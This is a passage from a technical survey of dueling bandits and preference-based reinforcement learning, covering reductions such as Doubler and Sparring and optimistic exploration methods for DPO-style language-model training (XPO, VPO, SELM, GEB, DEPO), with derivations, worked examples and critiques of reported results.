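Neither of these algorithms has a reference policy, whereas in the KL-UCB of Zhao and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues, KL is the penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref. For separate actions, Ji and colleagues use the ordinary bonus √(2 log(TK/δ) / N_t(a)), where δ is the allowed probability of error. The learner adds this bonus to the estimated reward, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and draws an action from the policy that would be optimal under the penalty if these optimistic rewards were true. The KL-LSVI-UCB of Zhao and colleagues is also a penalised method and is not related to KL-UCRL.

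## Learning from pairwise comparisons, 2009 to 2025

UCB and the other algorithms above need a numerical reward after every action. In 2009 Yue and Joachims studied a problem without such rewards. A search engine has several ways of ranking pages and must find the best one. Its users don't score rankings, but if the engine mixes the results of two rankings on one page, their clicks show which ranking they prefer. Problems of this kind became known as dueling bandits. In each round the learner chooses two actions, observes which of them won, and is evaluated on the quality of both.

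### Paying for two actions

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2018), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, use a simple version of the problem. Each action a has an average reward μ(a) between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. When a meets b,

P(a beats b) = (1 + μ(a) − μ(b)) / 2.

Theorists call the function that turns a difference in reward into a chance of winning the link function. Here it is linear, and in the Bradley-Terry model it is logistic. The regret of a round is the average shortfall of the two actions:

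μ(a*) − ( μ(a) + μ(b) ) / 2.

Regret is zero only when the learner plays the best action a* against itself, but the outcome is then a fair coin toss and gives no information. The learner has to compare two different actions to learn anything, so if there is a single best action, every informative round adds regret. The amount depends on the opponent. Suppose three actions have rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the learner is unsure about the middle one. Testing it against the best action adds 0.05 to regret each round and testing it against the worst adds 0.35, although under the linear link both opponents reveal its reward about equally well. The learner therefore needs a good opponent to keep regret low while exploring, but it doesn't yet know which actions are good.

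A comparison is also weaker evidence than a score. Under the linear link, an option whose reward is higher by Δ wins a comparison with probability 1/2 + Δ/2, so the gap to detect is only Δ/2. The number of trials needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the learner needs roughly four times as many comparisons as scores.

Dueling bandits cannot be much easier than ordinary ones. A learner that receives scores can try both actions of a pair, pick a winner by tossing a coin biased according to their scores, and pass the result to a dueling algorithm. Ailon and colleagues note that a conversion like this at most doubles the regret, so the lower bounds for ordinary bandits also apply to dueling bandits, up to a constant. It is harder to convert in the other direction, so that an ordinary bandit algorithm can learn from comparisons.

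### Doubler, MultiSBM and Sparring

Bandit algorithms such as UCB assume that each action has a fixed average reward. The obvious way to convert comparisons into rewards, giving an action 1 when it wins and 0 when it loses, violates this assumption because an action's chance of winning depends on its opponent. Ailon and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with this.

Doubler divides time into epochs of 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and keeps the opponent's behaviour fixed within each one. In each round, it draws the left action at random from the right actions it played in the previous epoch. A fresh copy of a bandit algorithm chooses the right action and receives the outcome. If the left actions have average reward μ′, a right action a wins with probability (1 + μ(a) − μ′)/2 throughout the epoch, so the copy faces an ordinary bandit problem in which a* is still the best action. On average,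 the left actions have the same loss per round as the previous epoch's right actions. If the bandit algorithm has regret of order √T, so does Doubler. If the bandit algorithm has regret of order log T, the bound for Doubler is of order log² T. The method also works with infinitely many actions, for example when rewards are linear in a feature vector.

MultiSBM removes the extra logarithm when there are K separate actions. It keeps K copies of the bandit algorithm, one for each possible left action. The right action of each round becomes the left action of the next, and the copy for that left action chooses the new right action and receives the outcome. Each copy therefore always compares actions against the same left action. Ailon and colleagues proved that for large T the regret is of order Σ_a log T / Δ(a), as it is for UCB, rather than K times the regret of a single copy, even though every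 copy has to find a* separately. As the copies learn to choose a*, it becomes the left action more often, so its copy runs in most rounds. The copies for poor actions run for only about log T rounds each, so the regret of each is of order log log T. The proof needs a bandit algorithm that very rarely chooses a poor action too often, and UCB meets this condition with slightly wider confidence intervals.

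Sparring uses two copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each side of the comparison. The copy whose action wins receives 1 and the other receives 0. Neither copy has a fixed opponent, and Ailon and colleagues could not rule out that both would get stuck on poor actions. They conjectured that Sparring's regret is close to the two copies' combined regret. In their experiments, Sparring had the lowest regret on all 16 test problems, ahead of the other two reductions and two earlier dueling bandit algorithms. The problems had six actions and ran for up to 32,000 rounds, and one used preferences estimated from a working search engine.

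Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, later proved strong bounds for a version of Sparring. Their argument starts from the fact that exactly one side loses in each round, so the two copies' losses add up to 1. Now pick any action k and suppose that each side had played k against the opponent it actually met. The expected losses would have added up to 2 − P(k beats left) − P(k beats right). The difference is

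P(k beats left) + P(k beats right) − 1,

which is twice the dueling regret relative to k, if regret is measured in chances of winning. Expected dueling regret is therefore exactly the average of the two copies' regrets. This holds for any set of preferences, whether or not rewards produced them.

However, each copy's opponent adapts over time, so the copies need guarantees that hold even when an adversary chooses the losses. UCB lacks such guarantees, so Saha and Gaillard used an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that has them and also has logarithmic regret on easier problems. The resulting dueling regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 for any preferences. When there is a Condorcet winner, an action that beats every other one more than half the time, the regret is of order Σ_a log T / Δ(a), where Δ(a) is now the winner's margin over a. With ten actions, margins of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first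 bound is about 12,650 and the second, with its constants, is about 6,100. Earlier bounds for Condorcet winners grew with the square of K or of 1/Δ.

### Treating the pair as one action

A simpler reduction treats the pair as a single action and its outcome as the reward. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, proved that this always fails unless all policies are equally good. The left side wins most often when the difference between the two policies is largest, so the highest-scoring pair has the best policy on the left and the worst on the right. Any algorithm whose regret on the reduced problem grows more slowly than T will come to choose such pairs almost all the time, and a more efficient algorithm will do so sooner. If the best policy earns 0.8 and the worst earns 0.2, the dueling regret is then 0.3 a round, or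 about 3,000 after ten thousand rounds.

Kausik and colleagues fixed the reduction by restricting the choice of both policies in each comparison. Their learner keeps a set of models consistent with the data and considers only policies that are optimal under at least one of them. It then plays the pair of policies whose difference in value is most uncertain. Either policy could still be optimal, so each is a useful comparison for the other, and the possible loss shrinks with the uncertainty. The regret is again of order √T. The method generalises a 2021 algorithm by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee.

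The quality of both policies matters when customers see both answers. If only the final policy counts, a poor opponent does no harm.

### A fixed opponent as a source of rewards

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) converted comparisons against a fixed trajectory into numerical rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, which lasts H steps in the Markov decision processes they study. Each trajectory τ has a total reward r(τ) between 0 and H, and a human comparing two trajectories prefers τ to τ′ with probability σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)), where σ here is any known, increasing link function. A preference-to-reward interface between the algorithm and the human does the conversion.

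1. Let B be the set of all candidate reward functions. Run a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, return the earlier answer if there is one.
3. Otherwise, compute r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every r in B. If all the values are within 2ε₀ of each other, return any one of them without asking the human.
4. If they are further apart, ask for m comparisons of τ with τ₀, and let ō be the share that τ wins. Return the number r̂ between −H and H for which σ(r̂) is closest to ō.
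5. After each such set of comparisons, remove from B every r for which Σ_i (r(τ_i) − r(τ₀) − r̂_i)² is greater than a threshold β, where the sum runs over all trajectories compared so far.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a trajectory that wins 670 of 1,000 comparisons gets the label log(0.67/0.33) ≈ 0.71.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so if the reference trajectory kept changing, each label would be relative to a different baseline. When every comparison uses the same reference τ₀, each label is the true reward minus the constant r(τ₀), which leaves the best policy unchanged. The reference can therefore be a poor trajectory, but it must be one that the learner actually produced, because a human may be unable to judge an artificial one.

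The bound on the number of questions combines two counts. Step 4 happens only if two functions in B disagree about τ by at least 2ε₀, in which case one of them is wrong by at least ε₀ although it fits all the earlier comparisons. The eluder dimension d limits how often this can occur, so at most d trajectories ever reach the human. Each label must also be accurate to about ε₀/(4√d), or else the accumulated errors could remove the true reward function from B. The error in ō is of order 1/√m, and converting ō to a reward magnifies it by up to 1/α, where α is the smallest slope of the link function between −H and H. So m must be of order d/(α²ε₀²), and the total number of comparisons is of order

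d² / ( α² g(ε)² ),

up to logarithms. Here g(ε) is the size of error in the reward labels that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate while still finding a policy within ε of the best, and ε₀ is set to half of it. For problems with few enough states to count, g(ε) is about ε/H.

The number of episodes is the same as for learning from true rewards with an algorithm of this tolerance. In this sense, Wang and colleagues describe preference-based learning as possible "with small or no extra costs". With the interface, the reinforcement learning algorithm explores, and the human answers only when the candidates disagree. This avoids asking about every trajectory, which would make the number of questions grow with the number of episodes. It also avoids learning the whole reward function in advance, which would require a separate exploration phase that can be as hard as the original problem.

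Learning from preferences requires extra human answers, and much of the increase comes from α. When τ beats τ₀ almost every time, the link function is nearly flat, so even a large number of answers gives little information about the size of the difference. In the Bradley-Terry model α shrinks exponentially with H, as the paper's conclusion acknowledges, and at H = 10 the factor 1/α² is already about 485 million. For comparisons of single steps in a problem with |S| states and |A| actions, Wang and colleagues bound the episodes by H³|S||A|/ε² and the questions by H²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the second bound is 10/α² times the first. The logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so this ratio is at least 160 even when α is as large as the model allows. These are worst-case bounds, and a real learner may need far fewer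 questions, but they do not show that using preferences adds little to the data required.

The eluder dimension d can also increase the number of questions, which grows with d². Because labels include an unknown constant, d has to measure the candidate functions with any constant added. For linear rewards, this is like adding one feature. For general classes, the bound on d that Wang and colleagues give grows like 1/ε.

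Step 4 also assumes that m answers about the same pair are independent. But a person who is asked the same question a thousand times will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about asking a person to rank K trajectories at once. In theory, such rankings can reduce the number of questions by a factor of up to K, but only if a person would rank several copies of the same two items independently.

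Wang and colleagues also modified an optimistic algorithm to use comparisons directly. It chooses the policy and model with the highest value relative to τ₀, considering only models that make the observed answers likely. The number of questions grows in proportion to d, whereas the interface's bound for the same kind of problem grows like d³. However, that number also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn, and it still includes the factor 1/α².

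### Why the link function must be known

The interface relies on a known link function with a positive slope. Wang and colleagues proved that neither condition can simply be dropped, using examples in which even the exact winning probabilities do not determine which action is best.

In the example with an unknown link, there are three final states. State 1 beats state 2 with probability 0.7, state 2 beats state 3 with probability 0.8, and state 1 beats state 3 with probability 0.903. A logistic link explains these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight lines, steeper near zero and flatter further out, explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let action a lead to state 1 with probability 0.61 and to state 3 otherwise, while action b always leads to state 2. Under the logistic link, a is worth about −0.02 and b is better. Under the other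 link, a is worth 0.005 and is the better choice. (The paper prints the two probabilities of action a the other way round, which would make b better under both links.)

The second example has a flat link, under which the better state always wins. State 1 always beats state 2, and both always beat state 3. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these results, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. If action a leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability and action b leads to state 2, a is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second, while b is worth 0 under both.

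The annotators' inconsistency is useful because the learner can tell how much better one outcome is only from how often annotators prefer the worse one. If all annotators always agreed, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. The order is enough when the learner can pick a final state with certainty, but the learner needs the distances to choose between gambles. It also needs them when its objective includes a KL penalty, even if the outcomes are deterministic.

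### Preferences that no reward function can produce

A link function with σ(0) = 1/2 makes preferences transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by Tversky in which people's choices broke this rule. Suppose three replies have the following chances of winning.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
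| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mixture: A 1/3, B 1/2, C 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If reply A usually beats reply B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no reward function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). There is also no Condorcet winner, a reply that usually beats each of the others, so a policy that always gives the same reply will usually lose to one of the other two.

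The mixture in the last row wins half the time against each reply, and therefore against any mixture of them. Such a policy is a von Neumann winner. Formally, it is a policy π* for which both players using π* is an equilibrium of the game

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Dudík and colleagues brought the von Neumann winner to dueling bandits in 2015, but the idea goes back to the 1960s in voting theory. A von Neumann winner always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner is the policy that always chooses it.

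Even when rewards exist, the von Neumann winner is guaranteed to maximise average reward only if each action's outcome is deterministic. Suppose action a yields a reward of 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, while action b always yields 1. Action a has twice the average reward of b, but under the Bradley-Terry model b wins about 58% of comparisons and is therefore the von Neumann winner. This happens because a very large difference in reward raises the chance of winning a comparison only slightly more than a moderate difference does.

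Wang and colleagues find a von Neumann winner using the same idea as Sparring. If the human's preference depends only on the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, two copies of an algorithm with guarantees against adversarial rewards control one trajectory each. One copy receives the outcome y as its reward and the other receives 1 − y. When both have low regret, neither could have done much better with any fixed policy, so they are in an approximate equilibrium. When there are few enough states to enumerate, the number of comparisons is of order |S|²|A|H³/ε². This bound does not depend on α because the method never converts winning probabilities into rewards. For linear problems with many states, the bound is of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, where d is the number of features.

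### Random draws instead of optimism

Most of the methods above that explore trajectories optimistically are hard to run. To find the most informative pair of policies, a learner with linear rewards has to maximise the elliptical bonus of the difference between their expected features. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) uses this criterion to design a set of comparisons in advance. Its learner first explores without human feedback, then sends all the pairs to annotators at once and fits the reward to their answers. It needs of order d²/(α²ε²) human answers, regardless of the number of states. But Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the bonus over policies is computationally intractable even with few states.

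Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace the maximisation with a random draw, as in Thompson sampling. In each round, the learner fits the reward parameters to all past comparisons by logistic regression. It then draws new parameters from a normal distribution around the estimate, which is wider in directions that past comparisons have tested less. Finding a good policy for the drawn reward is a standard reinforcement learning problem, so an ordinary algorithm can solve it. The human then compares one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. The draw is optimistic with at least a constant probability, which is enough to prove regret of order √(d³T/α), up to logarithmic factors, counting the regret of both policies.

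In a variant for pure exploration, the learner centres the draws on zero, so it ignores the estimate while collecting data. Its regret may then be linear, but after about d³/(αε²) comparisons it returns a policy within ε of the best. This bound has one more factor of d than that of Zhan and colleagues, but one fewer factor of 1/α. With d = 10, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and the horizon, the variant's bound is 10 million comparisons and theirs is 100 million. Both figures are far too high to be practical, but they show that the variant's guarantee weakens less when the link function is nearly flat.

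Asking a human in every round is slow, and many of the questions would be redundant. A second algorithm collects pairs of trajectories without asking questions until the determinant of the matrix of tested directions has grown by a set factor, which happens only about d log T times. It then selects questions from the batch greedily, each time choosing the pair that most increases the determinant computed from the questions asked so far. It stops when the selected questions are as informative, by this measure, as asking about every pair in the batch would have been. If fifty pairs differ in nearly the same way, a few questions about the most distinct pairs may be enough. The regret bound gets worse only by a constant factor. However, the algorithm isn't guaranteed to need fewer questions in the worst case. Sekhari and colleagues showed in 2023 that regret of order √T can require a number of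 questions proportional to T.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, running each one ten times with preferences generated from the task's built-in reward. All the versions performed about as well as standard reinforcement learning with the true reward. The version that selected its questions reached the highest reward and used considerably fewer comparisons than the others. This is evidence that selecting questions reduces the number of comparisons needed, but the task was easy and the simulated annotators followed the assumed preference model. The experiment does not show how much the random draws contributed, because every preference-based version used them.

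## Optimism in preference training of language models, 2023 to 2026

The preference-based learners above aim for the highest reward or the highest chance of winning. In 2023, researchers began studying how a learner should explore when its objective also includes a KL penalty, as it usually does for language models. They started from a training method that uses the penalty to avoid fitting a separate reward model.

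### How DPO turns a policy into a reward model

The exponential formula for the best policy, solved for the reward, gives the reward function for which a policy π would be best:

R_π(x, a) = (1/η) log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used this fact in direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose derivation Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) retrace in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. DPO chooses the policy that makes the observed choices most probable. If a⁺ is the winner of a comparison and a⁻ the loser, it minimises

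L_DPO(π) = − Σ log σ( (1/η) [ log( π(a⁺|x) / π_ref(a⁺|x) ) − log( π(a⁻|x) / π_ref(a⁻|x) ) ] ).

In the earlier example with three replies and η = 5, the best policy makes reply C 6.3 times as probable as under π_ref and reply A 0.19 times as probable. The logarithms of these factors are 1.84 and −1.66. Their difference divided by η is 0.7, the true gap between C's reward of 0.9 and A's reward of 0.2.

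DPO was designed for a fixed dataset. Online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, collects new data during training. In each round, the learner samples two replies from its current policy, receives a label for which is better, adds the comparison to its data and minimises the DPO loss again. This procedure does not favour informative replies. Theorists call it passive exploration because new replies come only from the policy's randomness.

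Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that passive exploration can fail when the penalty is weak (large η). For any η above about 11.5, they construct a two-action problem in which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first e^(η/8)/2 rounds has a value at least 1/8 below the best. This is about six rounds at η = 20 and about 134,000 at η = 100.

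The cause is a good action that π_ref almost never takes. Suppose η = 100, the two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and π_ref takes the better one four times in a million. The best policy almost always takes the better action and has a net value of about 0.88. A learner that starts from π_ref needs about 125,000 rounds on average to draw that action once. Until then, it only compares the worse action with itself, which provides no information for updating its policy.

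DPO shifts some probability to replies that nobody has compared. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, point out that the average of log(π/π_ref) over replies from π_ref is zero before training and equals −KL(π_ref‖π) afterwards. Replies typical of π_ref therefore lose log-probability on average, and some of the lost probability goes to unseen replies, but DPO's objective does not favor the promising ones.

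### A second policy chosen for information

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed the KL-penalised problem directly. Earlier theoretical work on learning from preferences had mostly studied maximising reward alone, for which the best policy is deterministic. Xiong and colleagues argue that this is a poor model of what developers want, because a policy that maximises a "safety reward", for example, may refuse to answer anything.

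Their online learner uses two policies. The first exploits the current reward estimate by using the exponential policy for it. The second explores, and the learner chooses it to differ from the first in ways that make the comparison informative. With linear rewards, the two policies' average features should differ in directions that past comparisons have tested little. Only the first policy counts toward the measured loss, so a poor second policy does not increase it, as it would in dueling bandits.

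With d features, the method finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of d²/ε² comparisons. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second policy is hard to find because nobody can search a large language model's possible policies for the most informative one.

One approximation that takes little compute is to draw several replies and compare the best with the worst. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Hoang Tran and others that does this with four replies, ranking them with a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. The language model it trained reached state-of-the-art results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which another language model judges the replies.

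### One extra term in the loss

In a single week of May 2024, three groups published nearly the same way to build optimism into DPO. Their methods are XPO (exploratory preference optimisation, by Xie and colleagues), VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation, by Cen and colleagues) and SELM (self-exploring language models, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues). All three start from the idea of choosing the reward function R that maximises

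Σ log σ( R(x, a⁺) − R(x, a⁻) ) + α max_π J(π; R),

where J(π; R) is the KL-penalised value of policy π if R were the true reward. The first part measures how well R explains the comparisons, and the second is the best value that R promises. If two reward functions fit equally well, the learner believes the more attractive one. The extra term has the same purpose as the one in feel-good Thompson sampling, but here the learner picks a single reward function instead of drawing one at random. Cen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker.

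As written, this objective has no maximum, because adding a constant c to every reward leaves the fit unchanged and raises the predicted value by c. The three methods therefore fix the constant. VPO requires the average reward under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, to be zero. SELM measures each reward relative to the reward of a reply from π_ref, which amounts to using π_ref as the calibration policy.

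Fixing the constant also makes the promised value easy to compute. For the policy π_R that is best under R, the quantity R(x, a) − (1/η) log(π_R(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) is the same for every reply a, and it equals the best value for that prompt. One can therefore average it over replies from any policy. Under π_cal the average of R is zero, which leaves

max_π J(π; R) = −(1/η) E_{a∼π_cal}[ log π_R(a|x) − log π_ref(a|x) ].

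A reward function promises a high value when its best policy gives low probability to the replies of the calibration policy. XPO's loss follows directly:

L_XPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + α Σ_i log π(ã_i|x_i),

where ã_i is a reply drawn from π_ref in round i, and α now includes the factor 1/η. In code, this is a change of one line.

Suppose that, in the three-reply example, the learner knows the rewards of A and B but has never tried C. It considers two reward functions, which give C rewards of 0.2 and 0.9. Both have the same DPO loss because no comparison involves C. With η = 5, the average of log π over replies from π_ref is −1.16 under the first function and −1.76 under the second, so the extra term favors the second. The resulting policy gives reply C 63% of the time, instead of 5% under the first. If C is poor, it loses its comparisons, the DPO loss of the second function rises, and the learner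 drops that function.

XPO also changes data collection by drawing one reply from the current policy and the other from π_ref, whereas online DPO draws both from the current policy. Xie and colleagues say that online DPO's sampling can prevent adequate exploration when the penalty is weak, even if π_ref covers the good replies. Comparing against a fixed source gives all the estimated rewards a common baseline, as with the fixed opponent of Wang, Liu and Jin.

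### What XPO guarantees

The proof rests on an exact identity. With R_π defined as above, any policy π satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) E_{π_ref}[ log π − log π* ] + ( E_π[R_π − R*] − E_{π_ref}[R_π − R*] ).

XPO's extra term encourages π to give low probability to replies from π_ref, which makes the first term small or negative. The part in brackets is the error in predicting how much better a reply from π is than one from π_ref. XPO compares such pairs, so its data reduce this error.

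The guarantee needs three conditions:

- The set of candidate policies Π contains the best policy.
- No candidate changes the log-probability of a reply by more than ηV_max, for some constant V_max. Without such a limit, the extra term could keep raising the probability of an untested reply.
- The coverability of Π, written C_cov, is finite. This is the smallest number C for which some single distribution over replies gives every reply at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it.

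XPO then finds a policy within ε of the best in on the order of C_cov log|Π| / ε² rounds, ignoring logarithms of T and factors polynomial in V_max and exponential in the reward range. The bound has no term like e^η. In the two-action problem where online DPO fails, C_cov is at most 2, because an even split between the actions covers both. Coverage by π_ref itself can be as poor as one part in e^(ηV_max).

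The guarantee is harder to interpret for language models, because the only general upper limit on C_cov is the number of possible replies. That number is so large that the bound is useful only if the candidate policies share enough structure. The extra term also makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as η grows. The proof extends to problems with several steps, provided that each action leads to only one possible next state, as adding a token to a text does.

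VPO's guarantee covers linear rewards with d features. It bounds regret by a term of order √(dT) · e^(2C + ηC), where C limits the size of the reward parameters. With C = 1 and η = 5, the exponential factor is about 1,100. This factor grows quickly as the penalty weakens, so the bound is of little use in the cases where passive exploration is most likely to fail.

### The language-model experiments of 2024

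Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on two small artificial problems, one with ten separate actions and one with fifty actions and linear rewards. On average over 50 runs, VPO with a well-chosen α had slightly higher regret than a learner without the extra term in the first 100 iterations but lower regret in the long run, as one would expect from exploration.

The evidence from language models is less clear. SELM used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 preference pairs, split into three portions, one for each round of training. For each prompt, the current model wrote a new reply, a small preference model ranked it against the two replies in the dataset, and training used the best and worst of the three. After each round, the new model became π_ref, whereas the theory keeps π_ref fixed. XPO's experiment kept it fixed and also ran for three rounds. Both experiments compared the method with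 DPO run in the same way but without the extra term.

The table gives scores after the third round, all as percentages. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates against a baseline model, corrected for reply length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | With bonus | GSM8K: start | DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 8.0 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
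| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from repeating DPO with fresh comparisons, and the bonus added at most about two points. After two rounds, SELM was slightly behind DPO on AlpacaEval with both starting models. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on such benchmarks can differ by three or four points between training runs with different random seeds, so a two-point gain from one run is weak evidence. In the conference version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) left the experiments out of the main text and described the paper's focus as purely theoretical.

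### The General Exploratory Bonus

In October 2025 a paper challenged the theory behind these bonuses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that adding the best promised value to the objective does not produce optimism at all. Under the KL penalty that value is

(1/η) log E_{a∼π_ref}[ e^(ηR(x, a)) ].

They then replace R with (1/η) log(π/π_ref), as DPO does. The expectation becomes the sum of π(a|x) over all replies, which is 1, so its logarithm is 0. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and the learner is running DPO.

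Under some other divergence penalties, the bonus remains but discourages exploration. With the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), as the penalty, the same substitution turns the bonus into the average of log(π/π_ref) over replies from π_ref. This average is largest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus rewards the learner for staying at its starting policy. Li and colleagues prove that the same happens for a broad class of divergences.

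The algebra is correct, but it depends on how the constant in the reward is chosen. Setting R equal to (1/η) log(π/π_ref), with no constant, amounts to assuming that the highest achievable value is zero under every reward function, so a bonus on that value could not distinguish between them. If instead the average reward under π_ref is zero, as in SELM, π_ref has a value of zero under every reward function, because its average reward and its penalty are both zero. Any reward function for which another policy is best must then have a highest achievable value above zero, so the bonus pushes the learner away from π_ref. This argument works for any divergence that is zero only when the two policies agree.

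Li and colleagues acknowledge that XPO, SELM and VPO are effective as implemented, but attribute this to "approximations and adaptations" that do not carry over to other divergences. One example is SELM's subtraction of a reward from π_ref. They also object that VPO's practical version replaces the calibration policy with rejected replies, whose average reward need not be zero.

The proposed remedy, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), drops the requirement that the bonus be the best value of R itself. It transforms the reward in a way that can depend on π_ref, which allows a wide choice of bonuses. The bonus must favor increases in a reply's probability more strongly the less often π_ref gives that reply. One version under the KL penalty subtracts the average of π(a|x) over replies from π_ref, and another adds the average of 1/π(a|x). In practice, the learner computes the bonus only on rejected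 replies, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. The bonuses of XPO, SELM and VPO are special cases of GEB.

Li and colleagues trained two models for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model choosing the winners. They measured how often the trained model beat its starting model. With Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and the KL penalty, DPO won 78.4% of the time, SELM 77.6%, VPO 78.6%, XPO 79.7% and the three GEB versions between 79.7% and 81.0%. With Llama-3-8B-SFT, DPO won 73.1%, SELM 74.2%, VPO 71.6%, XPO 72.4% and GEB between 74.3% and 75.0%. The earlier methods SELM, VPO and XPO each beat DPO on only one of the two models.

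The experiment also tested the bonus that Li and colleagues criticise, in the form it takes after their substitution. Under the KL penalty, its results were identical to DPO's, as the algebra implies. Under the Hellinger penalty, it lowered the win rate from 72.7% to 71.5% on Mistral and from 71.1% to 68.2% on Llama, while every GEB version raised it. GEB's results are more consistent than its predecessors', but most of its gains over DPO are between one and three points, about the size of the differences Xie and colleagues saw between random seeds.

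GEB's condition compares replies only by their probability under π_ref, so a reply that π_ref rarely gives still receives a large bonus after a thousand comparisons have shown it is poor. In UCB, by contrast, an action's bonus shrinks each time it is tried. XPO, SELM, VPO and GEB all rely on the growing weight of the comparisons to overcome the bonus.

### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

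*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) brings back a bonus that shrinks as data accumulates. Its method, DEPO, represents each reply by a vector φ(x, a), the average of the frozen reference model's last-layer activations, reduced to 512 numbers by a fixed random projection. A comparison has the feature vector ψ = φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²), and the uncertainty b_t about its outcome is the elliptical bonus of linear bandits, computed from the feature vectors of past comparisons. In the theoretical version, the learner adds b_t to the estimated difference in reward to get an optimistic estimate of the chance that its reply beats one from an earlier version of the policy, then adds this estimate to DPO's log-likelihood.

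DEPO's regret bound, measured in chances of winning, is of order d√T for d features, apart from a term for the number of candidate reward functions and a factor exponential in the size of the reward parameters. A second bound replaces d√T with √(dT/g), assuming that every direction in feature space receives an average squared signal of at least g in each round. This bound can improve on the first by no more than logarithmic factors, although Zhang, Tang and colleagues present it as an improvement for tasks with diverse data. They assume that ψ has length at most 1, so the squared signals in all d directions add up to at most 1. This means that g cannot exceed 1/d, and √(dT/g) is never below d√T.

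The measured results are better than the theory suggests. Three rounds of training from Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of 36.1 for DPO, 38.2 for XPO, 40.1 for POPO (a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues) and 41.6 for DEPO, with error ranges of 0.6 to 0.7. In a coding experiment, the learner compared two programs by how many tests each passed. The starting model solved 3.8% of medium LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 14.5% after training with DPO and 18.8% with DEPO. DEPO's comparisons were also spread over more directions in feature space than the other methods' comparisons.

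It is doubtful that the uncertainty estimate explains these gains. To save time, the training version evaluates the extra term only on past pairs of replies. There b_t is a fixed number inside the function σ, and it affects training only by changing the slope of σ, which sets how strongly each pair influences the policy. DEPO scales b_t so that a typical value is 0.02, which changes that slope by at most about 2%. (The printed training formula also gives the earlier policy's reply a positive sign, which would raise its probability, whereas the theoretical version lowers it.)

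The strength of the extra term mattered much more. With the best α, DEPO beat its starting model on 92.8% of AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by the preference model used in training. Doubling α cut this to 89.6%, below plain DPO's 91.2%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also found that drawing both replies from the current policy worked better than drawing one from the previous policy and one from π_ref. XPO's theoretical argument against drawing both from the current policy applies when penalties are much weaker and π_ref rarely gives the best replies. The second condition may not hold on a benchmark where DPO already does well.

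### Why the rate stayed at 1/ε²

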